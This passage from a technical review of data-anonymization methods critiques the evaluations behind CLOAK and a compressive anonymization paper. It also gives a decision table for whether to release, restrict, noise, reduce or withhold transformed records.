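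They did test retrained attackers on Motion Sense. One network identified gender correctly 54.0% of the time, and a larger Transformer 57.0%. The more common gender accounts for 57.0% of recordings in Chen and colleagues' version of the data, and the Transformer's accuracy varied by only 0.02 points between runs, so it had probably learned to give the same answer every time. This is good evidence for CLOAK, especially as the same 24 people appear in the training and test data, which should have helped the attackers. But the map was also trained on those people's data, and it might hide less about someone new. An auditor should ask for tests on new people and for retrained attackers on the other four datasets.

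One of the paper's MINE estimates also needs checking. For a set of face images, MINE estimated the mutual information between identity and gender at 0.097. If each person has a single gender label, identity determines gender, so the true value is the entropy of gender, which is 0.69 nats for an even split. The estimate would be right only if at least 98% of the images showed one gender, which would make 50% a poor baseline. Otherwise, MINE missed most of the dependence.

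### The evaluation of Informationally Compressive Anonymization

*Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) presents a system from Integrated Quantum Technologies, where Samuelson is an executive. The system compresses each record into a short list of numbers that predict the useful label well. It reduces a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit to two numbers, from which a simple classifier recognises the digit 98.6% of the time.

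The paper proves that nobody can always recover the original record, because a continuous map into fewer dimensions must send some different records to the same output. The proof doesn't show that a private class is hidden. A map that released only a patient's diagnosis would be just as impossible to reverse, even if the diagnosis were the private class. The paper's further argument, that an outsider who doesn't know the map faces infinite uncertainty about the record, contains a mistake. It treats an average over possible record sizes as infinite even if the probability of each size falls exponentially, but such an average is finite.

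The tests of attribute inference are more relevant. Samuelson gave attackers labelled examples of compressed records from eight datasets and compared their accuracy with a baseline that did not use the records. The attacker's accuracy was 35 points above the baseline at telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. It was almost 40 points above the baseline at recognising upper-body garments in pictures of clothing, so it was nearly always right on that task. But both attributes follow directly from the useful label, so any map that kept the label would reveal them. A better test would use an attribute that varies among records with the same label.

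On two sets of credit records the gain in accuracy was almost exactly zero, which does not rule out a leak.

The most doubtful verdict is for a set of songs, where the attacker gained 9.4 points with a p-value of 0.063, which Samuelson counts as no significant leak. If the error is roughly Gaussian and the test is one-sided, the 95% interval runs from about −3 to 21 points. An auditor could not approve a release on that basis. The same attack on a version with differential privacy gained 10.4 points with a p-value of 0.001, which the paper counts as a leak. The two gains are one point apart, so counting significant results makes the systems look more different than they are.

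### Choosing what to do

The data holder should decide how much leakage is acceptable before seeing the results, since it is easy to find reasons to accept a map that has already taken months to build. The findings then point to one of five decisions:

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| A proven limit is low enough, or all attacks stay near the baseline and more data does not help them | Release |
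| Attacks work only with labelled examples or side knowledge that few people have | Restrict access |
| Attacks work, but the recipient needs only averages or can tolerate large errors | Add calibrated noise |
| Attacks work better on the release than on the task's answer, and the recipient needs only the answer | Send only the answer |
| Attacks expose a rare class or a few people, and no other option keeps the data useful | Withhold |

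A public release is permanent, so it also has to withstand future attackers. If the only evidence for its safety is that attacks have failed, restricting access is safer, because the data holder can stop sending data when someone finds a better attack. It also helps to follow Samuelson's advice for compressed records, which is to remove identifiers, timestamps and row orders that would let someone match a record to a known person, prevent bulk downloads, and keep outsiders from running the map on their own data. These measures are much less effective if the recipient is the adversary and already knows the class of some of the people.

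Calibrated noise limits the leak regardless of the attacker. If all weights lie between 40 and 150 kg, their variance cannot exceed 3,025, whatever the population. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 143 kg then keeps the leak from one release below 0.1 bits. One such reading would be useless to a doctor, but the noise would add an error of only about 1.4 kg to the average of 10,000 patients.

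Sending only the answer works best when the patient's device can compute it. The device should send the answer without a confidence score, because a score can reveal more about the person. The auditor should also run the attacks on the answer alone, to measure what Stadler and colleagues call its fundamental leakage. If that leakage exceeds the acceptable level, the recipient should not get the answer either.

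A data holder that withholds any records has to withhold all of them. If a clinic released the transformed weights of all its patients except those who were underweight, each missing record would reveal that the patient was underweight.
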